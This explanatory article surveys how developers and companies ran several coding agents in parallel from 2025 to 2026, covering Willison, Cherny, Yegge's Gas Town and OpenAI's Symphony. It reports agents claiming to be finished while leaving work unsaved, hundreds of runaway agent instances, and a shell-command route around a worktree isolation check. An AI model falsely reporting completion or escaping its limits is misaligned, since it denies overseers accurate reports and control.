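# Running many coding agents in parallel: what developers and companies have reported since 2025

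## How developers came to run several coding agents at once

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a programming task in ordinary language, then reads the project's files, edits code and runs commands on its own until it finishes or has a question. Since 2025, a growing number of software developers have run several agents at the same time, each on its own task, and have spent their time assigning work, answering questions and checking results. It is still unclear how many agents one person can keep usefully busy, what sets the limit and what happens to the code. The answers people give depend a good deal on what they mean by "many agents" and how they counted.

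### One change, from task to merge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its coding agent, Claude Code, differs from a chatbot in that the developer describes the result and the agent works out how to build it while the developer watches, redirects it or walks away. A session is one continuous conversation with one agent. Each session has its own task and its own memory of the work. The memory is limited because a model can hold only so much text at once (its context window). Anthropic warns that performance drops as the window fills, so developers have a reason to start a new session for each task even when they work on one thing at a time.

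To see where a person comes in, take a task that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, printed in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the announcement of its own agent. A user of astropy, a Python library for astronomers, had reported that one function returned a wrong matrix when one model sat inside another. A fix would go roughly like this:

1. A person writes the task. Here the bug report nearly does the job, since its author had pasted in the input and the wrong output. For a new feature somebody first has to decide what they want.
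2. The agent reads the relevant files and, if the developer asks, writes a plan before it touches any code. A person reads the plan and approves or corrects it.
3. The agent edits the code, runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the software behaves as it should), reads the failures and tries again. It needs a person whenever it asks for permission or puts a question.
4. The agent saves its changes in git, the version-control system that most software projects use, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the shared code. This step can run without anyone.
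5. A person reviews the pull request, that is, reads the changes and judges whether they are right and whether the project wants them. If not, the work goes back to step 3 with comments.
6. Someone merges the pull request into the shared code, and the change has landed. If another change has altered the same lines in the meantime, git cannot combine the two by itself. Developers call this a merge conflict, and a person or an agent has to work out what the combined code should be.

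The second step is optional, but Anthropic's April 2025 guide, *Claude Code*, calls it crucial because Claude otherwise tends to jump straight to coding. For the fifth step, OpenAI insisted in its announcement that users should manually check all code from an agent before integrating or running it.

Most of the waiting happens in step 3. OpenAI said a typical Codex task took between 1 and 30 minutes, and on launch day the software engineer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) described getting a set of changes back about 8 to 10 minutes after submitting a prompt. Those figures are for an agent that runs unattended on OpenAI's servers. An agent in the developer's own terminal stops far more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on the company's usage records, the median Claude Code turn, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops,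 lasted about 45 seconds. Very few turns ran much longer, though the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also mentions systems of several agents that run for hours.

A 45-second wait is long enough to be annoying but too short to pick up another task and remember where it stood. A second session therefore makes more sense when runs are longer or when the developer lets the agent continue without asking. By default, Claude Code requests permission before it writes a file or runs many kinds of command, and a developer who has to approve every command can't leave the session for long. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by the time they had 750. Even with automatic approval, Claude Code still stops to ask questions.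 When it stopped of its own accord, the most common reason (35% of cases) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in another 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request.

In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research who regularly ran several agent sessions at once, and found that they consistently started a second session because the first was busy. One recalled the old joke about programmers loafing while their code compiles, and said that excuse was gone because having five or six sessions open meant answering the agents' questions almost constantly. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote that it is tempting to work on another feature while the agent is working, but that people should probably stretch or read a book instead. *ParallelPilot* describes a typical case in which a developer opens three Claude Code sessions,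 one for a user interface feature, one for a server bug and one for writing tests. The bug session asks for clarification while the other two continue. Then the interface session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks it to add a dark theme.

### Keeping the agents apart

If two agents work in the same folder, one can overwrite the other's edits or unknowingly run tests against the other's half-finished change. The simplest remedy is a separate checkout, a second complete copy of the project in another folder. According to Anthropic's guide, many of its engineers did this "rather than waiting". They made three or four checkouts, opened each in its own terminal tab, started Claude in each with a different task, and cycled through the tabs to check progress and answer permission requests.

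A worktree is a lighter option than duplicating a whole repository (a project's files together with their recorded history). Git can keep several working copies of one repository that share a single history, each with its own files and its own branch, a separate line of changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks a session in a worktree from editing files in the main copy and from pointing git at it, but an ordinary shell command that copies a file there gets through those checks. If the developer tells one session to stop asking for permission to run a command, that permission normally applies in every other worktree of the repository too. Someone has to install the project's libraries in each new worktree, and private settings files are not copied unless the developer lists them.

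Cloud sessions protect the developer's machine as well as the other agents' files. When OpenAI launched Codex, it ran each task in an isolated container on its own servers, loaded with the repository and at first cut off from the internet. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) described using the cloud for his riskier tasks and fresh checkouts for the rest. At launch, developers could not correct a cloud agent while it was working, and OpenAI acknowledged that delegating to a remote agent took longer than editing interactively.

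Separate worktrees postpone merge conflicts but don't prevent them, since two agents can still rewrite the same function, and the conflict appears when the second pull request tries to merge. For that reason, an Anthropic course tells engineers to split work into tasks that touch different files, and to run tasks that share files one after another in a single session. Some developers don't bother with separation. Peter Steinberger, whose account Willison quotes in *16 posts tagged "parallel-agents"*, ran three to eight agents in a grid of terminals, most of them in the same folder. He had tried worktrees and pull requests but kept going back to the shared folder because it got things done fastest. A small drawback of separation is that people lose track of their work. In February 2026, Willison reported that he had lost a whole feature and could not tell which branch, worktree, checkout or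 cloud session held it. It turned up in Claude Code's session logs.

### From tools to trend, 2025

The tools came out within a few months of each other, and their makers recommended running several agents at once from the start. Claude Code was still new when Anthropic published its guide in April 2025, and OpenAI released Codex CLI, an agent for the terminal, the same month. OpenAI released the cloud version of Codex on 16 May and advised developers to assign well-scoped tasks to several agents at the same time.

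Reports that ordinary developers were running several agents at once appeared in the autumn. Willison's post of 5 October described a sceptic's gradual conversion. Around the same time, Gergely Orosz wrote in *New trend*, an issue of his newsletter for software engineers, that he was seeing more engineers start several agents on separate tasks. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor built around AI, released version 2.0 on 29 October with running agents in parallel as one of its main features. Willison attributed the half-year delay to the models, which he thought had become good enough to drive these tools only in the preceding few months, with Claude 4 and GPT-5. This is plausible, because an agent that goes wrong after two minutes needs a person's attention before there is much time to work with another.

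### Three things "many agents" can mean

Someone who says they run twenty agents may be describing one of several quite different working days.

In the arrangement described so far, one person runs several sessions and does all the coordinating, which means deciding what each agent works on, noticing when one has stopped, and reading what it produced. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel*, which compares the company's own features, describes a single screen that lists every background session and marks the ones that need input. The screen makes the sessions easier to find, but each one still reports only to that person.

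A developer can also hand the coordination to an orchestrator, which is software or another agent that starts, assigns and restarts agents. In Cursor's experiments of January 2026, for example, planner agents wrote tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Hundreds of agents ran at once on a single project, too many for anyone to steer session by session. The human work shifts to stating the goal, building the orchestration system, and checking the result as much as people choose to.

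A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. It works in its own context window and returns a summary, so the main session does not fill up with material such as the contents of files that were searched only once. The developer may still be having a single conversation, but Claude Code can delegate to as many as a thousand copies of itself in one run, according to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Subagents do not necessarily work at the same time. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of long coding tasks with 354 runs for each agent, reports that the agent created subagents whose work never overlapped in time in 24.3% of Codex runs and 1.7% of Claude Code runs.

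Developers mix these arrangements, and the name of an arrangement does not always indicate how much work it leaves for the person. Claude Code has a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which works in its own worktree and opens its own pull request, so a single instruction can leave the developer with up to 30 pull requests to review. The number of agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who assigns the work and who reads the output. In the accounts that follow, reading the output is usually the hard part.

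### Where the evidence comes from, and how it can mislead

Much of the early evidence comes from blog posts by individual developers. These posts are the best source on how a working day goes, including the embarrassing parts, but people tend to write when they have something to show. Developers who tried several agents and went back to one mostly don't write about it. Orosz also noticed that the only people he had heard of using parallel agents successfully were senior engineers. When he asked Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, Ronacher said he used parallel agents less than before because there was only so much his mind could review. Ronacher's answer is public only because Orosz asked him. Orosz left open whether the practice makes engineers more productive or just makes them feel so.

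The companies that sell the tools are the next large source. An Anthropic support page calls three to five parallel sessions, each in its own worktree, the "biggest productivity unlock". Anthropic also warns in its documentation that running several sessions multiplies the use of tokens, the units of text in which the companies meter their models, so following the advice increases what customers consume. I would trust such pages on how to set up parallel sessions, but heavily discount their claims about how much it helps. Researchers sometimes repeat the companies' figures. Long and colleagues, in the background section of a research paper, cite Cursor's report that parallel agents can double the number of pull requests a team gets through in a week.

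Usage logs cover everyone who uses a product, not only those who choose to speak about it, but they have other problems. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, count Codex turns as simultaneous if they belong to different conversations and overlap for at least 30 seconds. This includes both someone who glanced between two windows for half a minute and someone who supervised both all afternoon. It also misses agents from other companies, such as those in the Claude Code terminals that Willison had open alongside Codex in October 2025. All the authors work for OpenAI or took part as its paid contractors, and they say that OpenAI's staff, who have no usage limits, do not represent the typical organisation.

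Outsiders can see records from GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, but can easily read too much into them. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) reports that 79.4% of the agent-written pull requests it covers were open at the same time as another agent's. This overlap matters for conflicts, but it is weak evidence of how many agents anyone was running. A pull request may stay open unread long after the agent has stopped, and two in one project may belong to different people.

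Interviews and experiments are limited mostly by their size and how participants were selected. Long and colleagues recruited 14 interviewees through an internal mailing list, asking for people with extensive experience running more than two sessions at once; seven were PhD interns. Interviews with such a group can show how people do the work, but not how many tried it and stopped. Their experiment had 16 participants and lasted 80 minutes. It compared the same people working with and without a planning and monitoring tool. Both conditions involved parallel agents, so it does not test whether running several sessions works better than running one.

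## Three developers' accounts: Simon Willison, Boris Cherny and Steve Yegge

Simon Willison, Boris Cherny and Steve Yegge have each publicly described how they work with coding agents, and the numbers they give range from one to tens of thousands. The numbers differ mostly because some count only agents that a person is watching, answering their questions and looking at their output, while others include agents supervised by another agent or by nobody. A person can watch only so many agents, but the number that can run unwatched depends mainly on money and computing power.

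### Willison: one significant change at a time

Until the autumn of 2025, Willison stuck to one agent at a time. Somebody had to review the code, and a single agent already wrote it faster than he could keep up with, so he thought a second might only put him further behind. He began running agents in parallel that October. He could still review and land only one significant change at a time, but he had found tasks he could start alongside it without adding much to his mental load, and he sorted them into four kinds.

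For research tasks, Willison needs only an answer and doesn't plan to keep the code. One of his examples is whether Yjs, a library for letting several people edit the same document, can work with a Python server to make a shared note-taking tool. An agent can build a rough version to find out. If a library is too new to be in the model's training data, he tells the agent to download the source code and read it.

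Questions about existing code take even less effort, since the agent changes nothing. Willison can ask where a program sets and reads its signed cookies and get a detailed explanation in a minute or two, even for a large project. He saves these explanations to paste into later prompts.

Small maintenance jobs change code that he intends to keep, but little is at stake. When a test suite prints a warning that the project relies on something due for removal, he gives the warning to an agent and tells it to run the tests and work out a fix, so he can carry on with what he was doing.

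The remaining kind is substantial work that Willison has specified closely. To review unsolicited code, he has to work out what it is for, whether the project needs it and whether the approach suits later plans before he looks at the details. If he has already settled those questions and told the agent exactly how to build the code, he only has to confirm that the result matches. Writing the specification takes up part of the time this saves, which may be why it made his reviews lighter without lifting his limit of one significant change.

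He often started cloud tasks from his phone. He let an agent work without asking for approval when he was confident that no malicious instructions could reach it. In October he was closely watching one agent while a few others ran on tasks he had chosen because they needed little of his attention.

Five weeks later Willison had six terminals open at once, which he called probably his most extreme case so far. A new version of Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data, meant that he had to update a long list of plugins, and he had done 35 by then. He gave Codex the same prompt in six plugin repositories, telling it to run the tests, read the errors, consult his written upgrade guide, apply fixes and repeat until the tests passed. He also told it to replace some configuration files with a copy from another plugin and report any notable differences. He could manage six agents because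 he had refined the prompt over earlier upgrades, each agent had its own repository, and the task was the same every time, so he already knew what a good result looked like. The agents count as watched because they reported to him, but each needed very little attention.

By April 2026, Willison was saying on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast that he could set four agents to work on four different problems and be "wiped out for the day" by about 11 a.m. (Willison, 2026, *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*). He said that using the agents well took every inch of his 25 years of experience. He had not complained of exhaustion when he described running six identical upgrades five months earlier. Two remarks can't prove much, but they suggest that the number of distinct problems tires a person more than the number of terminals does.

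Programmers have traditionally asked for two to four uninterrupted hours because it takes time to build up a mental picture of the code. In the same conversation, Willison said he now needed only two minutes every so often to tell an agent what to do next, and could do other things in between. He writes much of his code on his phone. This way of working helps someone running one agent. With four agents, though, the decisions come close together, and most of them are hard because the agents have already done the typing.

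His view of the limit had also changed. In October he had worried about reading code fast enough. In April he said that the latest models, from November 2025 on, did what he told them almost all of the time, and that he no longer typed about 95% of the code he produced. He now saw testing ideas as the bottleneck. He would often build three prototypes of a feature because they took so little effort, but he had no confident way to decide which was best. He had also begun to distrust his own finished software. In an hour he could produce a library with documentation and tests that looked like several weeks' work, but he didn't believe in it because nobody, including him, had used it. Some of his programs had taken less time to build than it would have taken to try them out properly.

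He also described people losing sleep because their agents could be working for them. They would stay up another half hour to start a few more tasks, then wake at four in the morning. He called this unsustainable and saw an element of gambling in it. Yegge, who is far more enthusiastic, had made the same comparison to gambling a few weeks earlier.

### Cherny: five numbered tabs, then tens of thousands

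Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and heads the product at Anthropic, published his own routine at the start of 2026. VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow* quotes him as saying that he ran five Claudes in parallel in his terminal, numbered the tabs 1 to 5, and relied on system notifications to know when one needed input.

He watched all five sessions himself. Notifications showed him which one had stopped, so he did not have to cycle through the tabs, but he still had to remember what the session was about and what he had decided the last time he looked at it. The numbers on the tabs at least kept each task in a fixed place. A user who copied the arrangement said it felt more like StarCraft, a strategy video game in which the player directs many units at once, than like traditional coding.

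Cherny later gave much higher figures. He told a conference in Aspen on 8 June 2026 that he had been managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning, and that on some days he managed thousands or tens of thousands. He also said he had not written a line of code by hand in eight months (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he...*, *Fortune*).

He explained in the same session that a developer's Claude Code now has subagents that are other Claudes, and that the user no longer prompts them because "it's actually another Claude that does the prompting". So nearly all of the tens of thousands run without him watching them. He would not have time to watch them all anyway, since spending ten seconds on each of 10,000 agents would take about 28 hours. The headline describes him as managing them "at once", but it is based on the phrase "some days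 it's", which could equally describe a day's total of short-lived agents. In that case, far fewer might be running at any one moment.

It is harder to tell where Cherny directs his own attention. He said Claude Code had begun to look through GitHub and the social network X for things to build next, and that he often woke to find it had already acted on various ideas. It also carried out its own security review. When agents choose, do and check the tasks, a person can set a direction at the start or decide what to keep at the end. Goldman does not report how many of the results Cherny looked at or how many he threw away. The report does include his claim that Anthropic's code output had grown eightfold since the beginning of the year, but that figure measures only how much the agents produce.

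Cherny also didn't face a bill like a customer's. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike responds to OpenAI engineers who had written that it cost them almost nothing to have an agent explore an idea and then throw the result away. He points out that employees of the companies that make the models are shielded from the price of tokens. For everyone else, he argues, cloud agents get expensive for the same reasons as cloud computing: it is easy to start a lot of work at once, each unit of work costs more than it would on a laptop, and waste can go unnoticed. His argument also applies to Anthropic's staff, so Cherny's five tabs are a much better guide to what another developer could do than his tens of thousands.

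### Yegge: a town of agents

Steve Yegge has been a programmer for 40 years and became known for long, ranting blog posts about the industry. Around the start of 2026 he released Gas Town, an orchestrator that at first ran mostly Claude Code. In his launch post, quoted by Appleton in *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, he said he had built it in 17 days, with 75,000 lines of code and 2,000 commits (saved sets of changes).

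In an interview on the Software Engineering Daily podcast, *SED1908 Steve Yegge* (2026), Yegge explained how a developer gets to that point. As people learn to predict what an agent will do, they trust it more and become less patient waiting for it. They start more agents until they can no longer remember what each one is doing or which ones are waiting for others. Yegge had these team coordination problems while working alone, and Gas Town was his attempt to have more agents handle them.

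Gas Town is built on Beads, an earlier tool of Yegge's that gives agents a list of tasks to read and update. DoltHub's *A Day in Gas Town* (2026) describes Beads as a command-line program that stores tasks in a folder inside the project, so that an agent can continue longer work and recall what came before. Each task, or bead, has an identifier, a description, a status and an assignee, and can point to other tasks. An agent that notices an unrelated fault can file a bead about it and continue with its own task. Git stores the list, so ending a session loses nothing essential. This lets Gas Town end sessions freely to keep each agent's context short.

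The roles have names from a comic-book town. Here is what happens to a request, according to the README of version 1.0.0 from April 2026, which pkg.go.dev's *Gas Town* (2026) reproduces:

1. The person tells the Mayor, an agent that serves as the main point of contact, what to build. The Mayor breaks the request into beads and bundles them into a "convoy", so that their progress can be followed together.
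2. Workers called polecats take one bead each. Every polecat works in its own git worktree, and its session ends when the task does.
3. An agent called the Witness looks after the polecats of one project. It detects the ones that are stuck and prods or restarts them. Another, the Deacon, patrols all projects and takes on what a Witness cannot fix.
4. A finished polecat submits its changes to the Refinery, the agent in charge of merging. The Refinery tests a batch of changes together and merges all of them if they pass. If they fail, it splits the batch to find the faulty change and merges the good ones.
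5. The Mayor summarises the result for the person.

Yegge spent his own time with the "crew", another group of agents, holding long design conversations. Polecats get small, well-specified tasks and little background, but he loads crew members with documents first because, in his experience, a model makes better strategic choices when it has the reasons for a task as well as the instructions. Klabnik, in *How to think about Gas Town*, sees familiar engineering under the odd names. Supervisors that restart failed workers, and workers that exchange messages through mailboxes, are old ideas from Erlang, a programming language long used in systems that must not go down.

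The hierarchy does the assigning and checking that the developer would otherwise do, and Appleton, who works on a research team at GitHub, points out that talking to one Mayor takes less effort than switching among tabs. The developer still has to supply enough work to keep the agents busy. Yegge wrote in his launch post that Gas Town got through plans so fast that he had to do a great deal of design to keep it supplied. Appleton thinks he did too little design when building Gas Town itself, and that its tangle of overlapping concepts came from adding parts until it ran. She says she had only tried it lightly, but friends who had used it more told her that it suited Yegge's way of thinking and nobody else's.

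#### How many agents he ran, and what he stopped doing

Yegge did not give a single figure for his own fleet in the interview. He suggested that a developer should be able to handle about eight agents by hand before trying something like Gas Town, which Appleton describes as running dozens. Yegge also mentioned two friends who ran 20 agents each. The largest number he gave was 320, the count of runaway Claude Code instances he had recently had to kill on his machine, each taking about a gigabyte of memory. Evidently neither he nor his supervisor agents had been keeping track of what was running. Around the same time, he read fan fiction in which the mayors of several Gas Towns fought one another with soldier agents, and he at first took it for a true report because he had just been clearing out the runaways.

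Yegge's rule was never to watch agents while they worked. For about six months he had followed every one and stepped in whenever a change looked odd. Then he decided that agents would make mistakes as ordinary engineers do, and that he would find the mistakes later. From then on he checked the crew agents in turn, each only after it had stopped, and left the polecats to the Witness. Some crew agents reported that they were finished but had left work unsaved or tasks open, so he took them through a closing checklist. When an agent really had finished, he discussed the next hard problem with it before moving on to another.

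Yegge said the crew finished about eight in ten of the hard problems he gave them, and the other two got lost. Sometimes he could find the lost design again, and sometimes he had to start over. He had to ask the agents how features of his own software worked, including its plug-in system, which he had approved but no longer remembered. He said that keeping track of what Beads and Gas Town were supposed to do was a huge task in itself.

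Yegge had also written at the launch that he had never seen Gas Town's code and never cared to. He told Software Engineering Daily that a program written this way still needs constant review passes, and that he was about a month behind on them for Beads. He said Beads' code was "garbage right now", although it passed its tests and people were using it, and he expected to have it cleaned up within weeks. For changes he thought important, such as moving Beads to a new database, he ran repeated rounds of review and asked the database's makers to check the work too. He called quality a choice, and cited a friend, one of the best engineers he knew, who reviewed everything the models produced and insisted that his code had become better for it. That is a fair point, but the friend gets that quality by reviewing everything, which Yegge had stopped doing in order to run so many agents.

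He was tired as well. He said he took naps throughout the day and felt like a factory manager running around to keep a brand-new team busy, one that was smart but a little clueless. He also said that a person keeps starting agents until at least one is always waiting for input, and that better tools only bring the person back to that point with more agents. He meant this cheerfully, since there is always something new to look at, and he compared the feeling to a slot machine. But it follows that once one agent is always waiting, adding another mostly lengthens the queue, and how much gets done depends on how quickly the person can deal with each agent.

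#### The bill

Yegge warned readers that Gas Town was "expensive as hell". He was on his second Claude account to get around Anthropic's spending limits, and from that Appleton guessed that he spent between $2,000 and $5,000 a month. She also thought waste inflated the cost, since work got lost and agents fixed the same bug more than once. In *Thoughts on Welcome to Gas Town*, de hÓra writes that the cost was also structural, because Gas Town had no logic in ordinary code and so every decision required an agent to use tokens. By the April version, an ordinary program handled part of the supervision by checking on the agents every three minutes, but it still set off a chain of AI agents.

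Appleton calculated that if a better-designed version made a senior developer two or three times as fast, it would easily be worth $1,000 to $3,000 a month, against a US salary of about $10,000 a month. Her conclusion depends on the speed-up, which she doesn't measure, and her price may be too low. DoltHub, the company whose database Yegge was moving Beads onto, paid metered rates for its trials. DoltHub's *Two Weeks in Gastown* (2026) reports that the company's second long test cost about $6,000 in Claude API calls. That is about $13,000 a month, more than the developer's salary in Appleton's calculation. A first serious attempt is likely to be wasteful, so a practised user would probably pay less. DoltHub's bill is still a better guide than Yegge's own spending to what the agents' work costs without a flat-rate subscription.

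#### What outside users found

DoltHub had a commercial reason to like Gas Town, and its founder is an old colleague of Yegge's from Amazon, so its reservations about the code deserve some weight. DoltHub's *A Week In Gas Town* (2026) uses the phrase "write-only code", which it credits to the investor Joe Ruscio. DoltHub warns that people who read what Gas Town produces lose the speed that many agents bring, and it advises anyone trying to make sense of an 8,500-line set of changes to go back to a single Claude Code session. It therefore chose a trial project whose code it didn't need to read.

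The April test aimed higher, at a product the company could ship, trust and maintain for years. DoltHub went into it with no confidence in the code the agents would generate, but thought developers would have to learn to verify such work reliably while reading a vanishingly small part of it. How to do that in general remains an open problem, and the studies of review covered later in this reference bear on it. The two articles together make it fairly clear that Gas Town users must either read the output, which limits them to the speed of a reviewer, or find some other reason to trust it.

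Another early user wrote on DEV Community that he was managing as many agents as he could keep track of and fit into his Claude subscription, and he tied the number to his attention span and memory. The first version of Gas Town did not help much with either. He had to keep running a command to find out what work was outstanding or had dropped out of sight.

### How Gas Town ended

In the February interview, Yegge said engineers at Anthropic had told him that Gas Town looked to them like a set of workarounds for faults in their models. He therefore expected it to become a flatter system with fewer roles as the models improved. He thought one or two more model releases, by about the summer, would make orchestrators good enough for the average developer to trust.

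In May 2026 Yegge, in *Steve's Press*, quoted his own admission that he had expected the architecture to get simpler as the models advanced and that it hadn't. The same page records the launch of a hosted Gas Town, sold as a cloud service by the company Kilo. In the author's note to *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026), he says that as of May he had moved all his work from Gas Town to Gas City, a successor that lets people build their own orchestrators.

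In August, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Yegge wrote that he had only ever used Gas Town to build itself, though it was meant to be reusable. He blamed its collapse on the change from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Gas Town had been working brilliantly up to 4.6, he wrote, but with 4.7 the agents always had "just two more things" to adjust in it before they were ready for real work.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with what he said when those earlier models were current. In February he spoke of stalled workers, runaway workers and lost designs, and said that Gas Town broke "a lot" even with the one model strong enough to run it reliably. He also said that he had been too busy building Gas Town to try it on Wyvern, his video game. Because he used the agents only to build Gas Town, his experience does not establish that dozens of agents speed up ordinary software development. It does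 show that an orchestrator of this kind can depend on how one model behaves, and that a model upgrade can break it.

### Checking the larger counts

Gas Town's README on pkg.go.dev says that 4 to 10 agents become chaotic without a system like Gas Town, which it says scales comfortably to 20 or 30. It also says that with 20 to 50 agents or more, it becomes difficult to spot the stuck ones in the stream of activity. Gas Town therefore has a separate "problems view", which sorts agents into states such as working, stalled and "zombie" (an agent whose terminal session has died) and lets the developer prod or restart the selected one. The view helps the developer check whether agents are still running, but it doesn't assess the quality of their work.

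Developers who describe looking closely at the work report running far fewer agents. Appleton had a handful going, paid close attention to their changes and regularly read the code. Kevin Ball, who interviewed Yegge and manages engineers, said he ran three to five, sometimes more. He was struggling to keep his mental picture of the software up to date with his own agents' work, and each member of his team was running agents too. OpenAI's engineers also reported three to five sessions.

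Yegge described two friends, running 20 agents each, who got angry with a colleague for building on what they had all agreed two hours earlier, because the two of them had made six decisions since. He told the story as a warning that if people moving at that speed hide their work for even a short while, the others will have changed so much that nobody can fit the hidden work back in. He didn't say what the friends were building or how much of it they kept. Even if they were watching all 40 agents between them, they were limited by how quickly a third person could find out what they had decided, which the number of agents doesn't measure.

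## OpenAI's engineers: three to five sessions, then an agent for every ticket

Yegge stopped reading his agents' code because he had decided that ordinary mistakes could wait. A small team at OpenAI came to do much the same gradually, as it worked through one bottleneck after another, and it has published more than he has about the checks that replaced reading.

### A product nobody typed

In late August 2025 the team made the first commit to an empty repository, under the rule that Codex, not people, would write everything, including the code, tests, documentation and build scripts. Lopopolo (2026), the engineer behind the rule, reports in *Harness engineering* that after five months the repository held about a million lines. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. These figures are consistent, since 1,500 pull requests at that rate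 take about 430 engineer-days, or four people working for five months. They also imply more than 600 lines per pull request and over 2,000 lines per engineer per day, which few people could read carefully for months.

The product is a desktop application with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some testers outside. Lopopolo estimated that writing it by hand would have taken ten times as long, but this is a guess, since nobody built a hand-written version to compare.

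In Latent Space's podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone. The engineers had to watch the code closely, and each could do at most one or two things at a time. When Codex failed at a task, they asked what it was missing, got it to build that, and tried again. Lopopolo calls this harness engineering. The harness is the tools, instructions and automatic checks around the model.

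Much of the harness lets agents test their own work. Each worktree can start its own copy of the application, with separate logs and performance measurements. Codex can click through that copy, reproduce a bug, fix it and check the result. Single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

To keep the code uniform, the team divided the application into fixed layers and allowed dependencies between them in one direction only. Linters, which are programs that scan code for rule violations, enforce this along with naming conventions and limits on file size. The team wrote the linters' error messages to include instructions for the agent on fixing each violation. The application has some 500 packages, which Lopopolo admitted to Latent Space is excessive for seven people. But he thinks of each person as equivalent to 10 to 50 engineers, and the package boundaries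 keep them from interfering with one another's work.

The team first put all its guidance in one long instruction file, which took up room the agent needed for the task and soon went out of date. They cut it to about 100 lines that point to other documents in the repository. An agent can't use a decision that exists only in a chat thread, so decisions have to go into the repository too. For example, when a missing timeout triggers an alert, Lopopolo can ask Codex to add the timeout and amend the reliability document to require one on every network call.

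Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a write-up of a later interview with Lopopolo, reports that review became the next bottleneck when the third engineer arrived and pull requests began to come in faster than the team could review them. Codex copies the patterns it finds in the repository, including bad ones, and for a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Then they wrote their preferences down as rules and set background agents to look for violations and open small pull requests to fix them, most of which a person can approve in under a minute.

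Agents took over most of the ordinary reviewing as well. Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and answers their comments until they are satisfied. At first some of these exchanges never ended, because the agent that wrote the code gave in to every comment. The team had to tell the reviewing agents to lean towards merging, and the writing agent that it could reject or postpone suggestions. People may review a pull request but don't have to, and Lopopolo told Latent Space that most human review now happens after the merge. He concedes that such loose rules would be irresponsible for a team with low output, but argues that when agents produce far more than people can attend to, waiting holds the team up more than making corrections does. It helps that the product is an app with releases, so a person still has to approve a test of each version before users get it.

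As a result, the engineers lost track of their own software. One of them replaced the tool Codex used to operate the app, and Lopopolo, who was using that tool, didn't know. The team's seven people now spend 45 minutes a day in a meeting, largely to tell one another what has changed, which takes more than five hours of working time in total. Lopopolo also says the team doesn't yet know whether a codebase written entirely by agents stays coherent over years, and that nobody should expect the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

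### Three to five sessions

Even after agents did most of the reviewing, the engineers still steered them. At the end of December 2025, the team was at about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. After the holidays it switched to a new model, GPT-5.2, and the rate rose to between five and ten with no other work on the repository. This made Lopopolo's day harder, because more work came back to him every hour. He told Latent Space that constantly switching between terminals was very taxing and that he was worn out by the end of the day.

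On 27 April 2026, OpenAI published *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026), which reports that most people could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time before context switching (moving attention from one task to another and recalling where it stood) became painful. Beyond that, productivity dropped. Engineers forgot which session was doing what, jumped between terminals to nudge agents back on track, and had to work out why long tasks had stalled halfway.

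The three engineers were describing what they saw around them, and they don't say how many people they observed, what those people were working on or how they could tell that productivity fell. They were also introducing a tool meant to get round the limit, which gave them a reason to stress it. Still, OpenAI sells these agents and had little to gain from a low number, and the figure matches Cherny's five tabs and Ball's three to five agents. The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* made the claim stronger, reporting that it was nearly impossible to run more sessions than that without switching between them ruining productivity. The original claim was about how many sessions people could comfortably run while steering each one by hand. The next section covers OpenAI's usage records, which measure something broader.

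### From ticket to merged code

The engineers decided to stop assigning sessions by hand. They first tried a single Codex session that watched the team's task list and started subagents for new tasks, but it wasn't very reliable. It grew into Symphony, an orchestrator that OpenAI released as a written specification with one working version as an example. Other teams can give the specification to a coding agent and ask it to build the program.

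Symphony takes its work from Linear, a web service where teams keep tickets. Each ticket describes one piece of work and has a priority and a status, such as Todo or In Progress. Symphony assigns an agent to every open ticket. The numbers in the steps below are the specification's defaults, and the statuses from Human Review onwards come from the workflow that each team sets up.

1. Someone files a ticket. At OpenAI this includes a product manager and a designer, who don't need a copy of the code. Agents also file tickets when they notice a problem outside their own task.
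2. Every 30 seconds, Symphony reads the board and looks for tickets marked Todo or In Progress. It takes them in order of priority and then age, and leaves a new ticket alone while it depends on an unfinished one. It runs at most ten agents at once.
3. Symphony creates a folder for the ticket, combines the ticket's text with the team's standing instructions, and starts Codex in that folder. The folder survives restarts.
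4. The agent works and normally updates the ticket itself. After each turn Symphony checks the status, and if the ticket is still active it tells the agent to carry on. If somebody has cancelled the ticket, Symphony stops the agent.
5. If five minutes pass without any activity from Codex, Symphony kills the session and schedules another. It waits 10 seconds after the first failure and doubles the wait after each further one, up to five minutes.
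6. The agent opens a pull request, attaches evidence such as a video of the feature working, and moves the ticket to Human Review.
7. A person accepts or rejects the work. A rejected ticket goes to Rework, where Symphony throws away the pull request and the working copy and starts again from nothing. Before that, the engineer is supposed to find out why the agent went wrong and fix the cause.
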